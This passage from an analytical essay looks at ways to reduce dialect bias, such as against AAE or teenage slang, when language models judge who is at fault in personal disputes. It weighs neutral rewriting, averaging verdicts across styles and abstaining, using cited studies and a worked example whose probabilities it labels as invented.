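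Other evidence is more favorable to rewriting. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found that models keep the core content of texts when they polish them. Polishing also reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21–50%, which is roughly what a neutral judge needs. But at least half of the variance remained, so a judge might still tell the narrators apart. Keeping the "core content" is also a loose standard for moral verdicts, since dropping the word "usually" from the car story could change who is at fault.

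A system could generate several rewrites and keep the one closest to the original position. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes a pilot of this method for political writing, where AI help had made writers seem more extreme. One model estimated the stance readers would perceive in each AI-written paragraph, and another estimated the stance they would perceive in the writer's own version. For moral accounts, the second model would have to interpret the original dialect, which could introduce the same bias.

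A rewrite can keep every event and still lose evidence. Changing *surprise surprise, she missed the interview* to "she missed the interview" removes the narrator's spite, which was evidence in the cousin's favor. The rewriting model could add a note that the narrator sounds pleased, but it would then be judging tone, where a prejudice about dialect is most likely to matter.

### Averaging over styles, or declining to answer

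Instead of choosing one neutral style, a system could rewrite each account in several styles and average the verdicts. These probabilities for the car story are invented:

| Version the judge reads | Chance of blame, accurate rewrites | Chance of blame, AAE original misread |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| AAE | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Teenage slang | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Misspelled | 0.50 | 0.70 |
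| Average | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Without averaging, the teenager is twice as likely to be blamed as the standard narrator. Averaging over accurate rewrites gives all four narrators a 0.45 chance of blame. This treats them equally, but the standard narrator is now more likely to be blamed than before, and 0.45 may not be the right figure.

The last column shows the case where the narrator wrote in AAE and the rewriting model misreads *she be bringing it back* as describing a single occasion. All three rewrites contain the mistake, so the narrator's chance of blame rises from 0.40 to 0.60. Averaging doesn't cancel this error as it would a random one, because most of the versions share it.

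The system could also decline to give a verdict when the versions disagree. If it reads each accurate version once, the chance that all four verdicts match is

0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12,

so it would decline 88% of the time. But a model that ignored style completely and blamed the narrator 45% of the time in every version would decline 87% of the time. Disagreement between single readings mostly shows that the case is close. To find out whether style is responsible, the system would have to read each version many times and compare the averages, which could mean forty or more readings for one quarrel.

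Having a model read only the narrator's own text several times would take less computation, but it could be unfair in a new way. When Kondapally and colleagues had three models rate the same tweets repeatedly, all three were less consistent on AAE than on SAE. DeepSeek-V3's consistency score for intelligence was 0.71 for SAE tweets and 0.56 for AAE tweets. A system that declined to give a verdict whenever its readings disagreed might therefore decline more often for AAE narrators. Repetition doesn't remove the bias either, since the gaps in trait ratings persisted after the researchers took a majority vote over five runs.

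The main experiments on moral verdicts did not test averaging verdicts across versions of a post written in different styles. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took a majority label for each original post, which reduces noise but leaves any effect of the post's style in place. Declining to answer when the versions disagree would also need a trial with real users, some of whom have nobody else to ask. A chatbot could instead ask about the fact that seems to be causing the disagreement, such as how often the car comes back empty.
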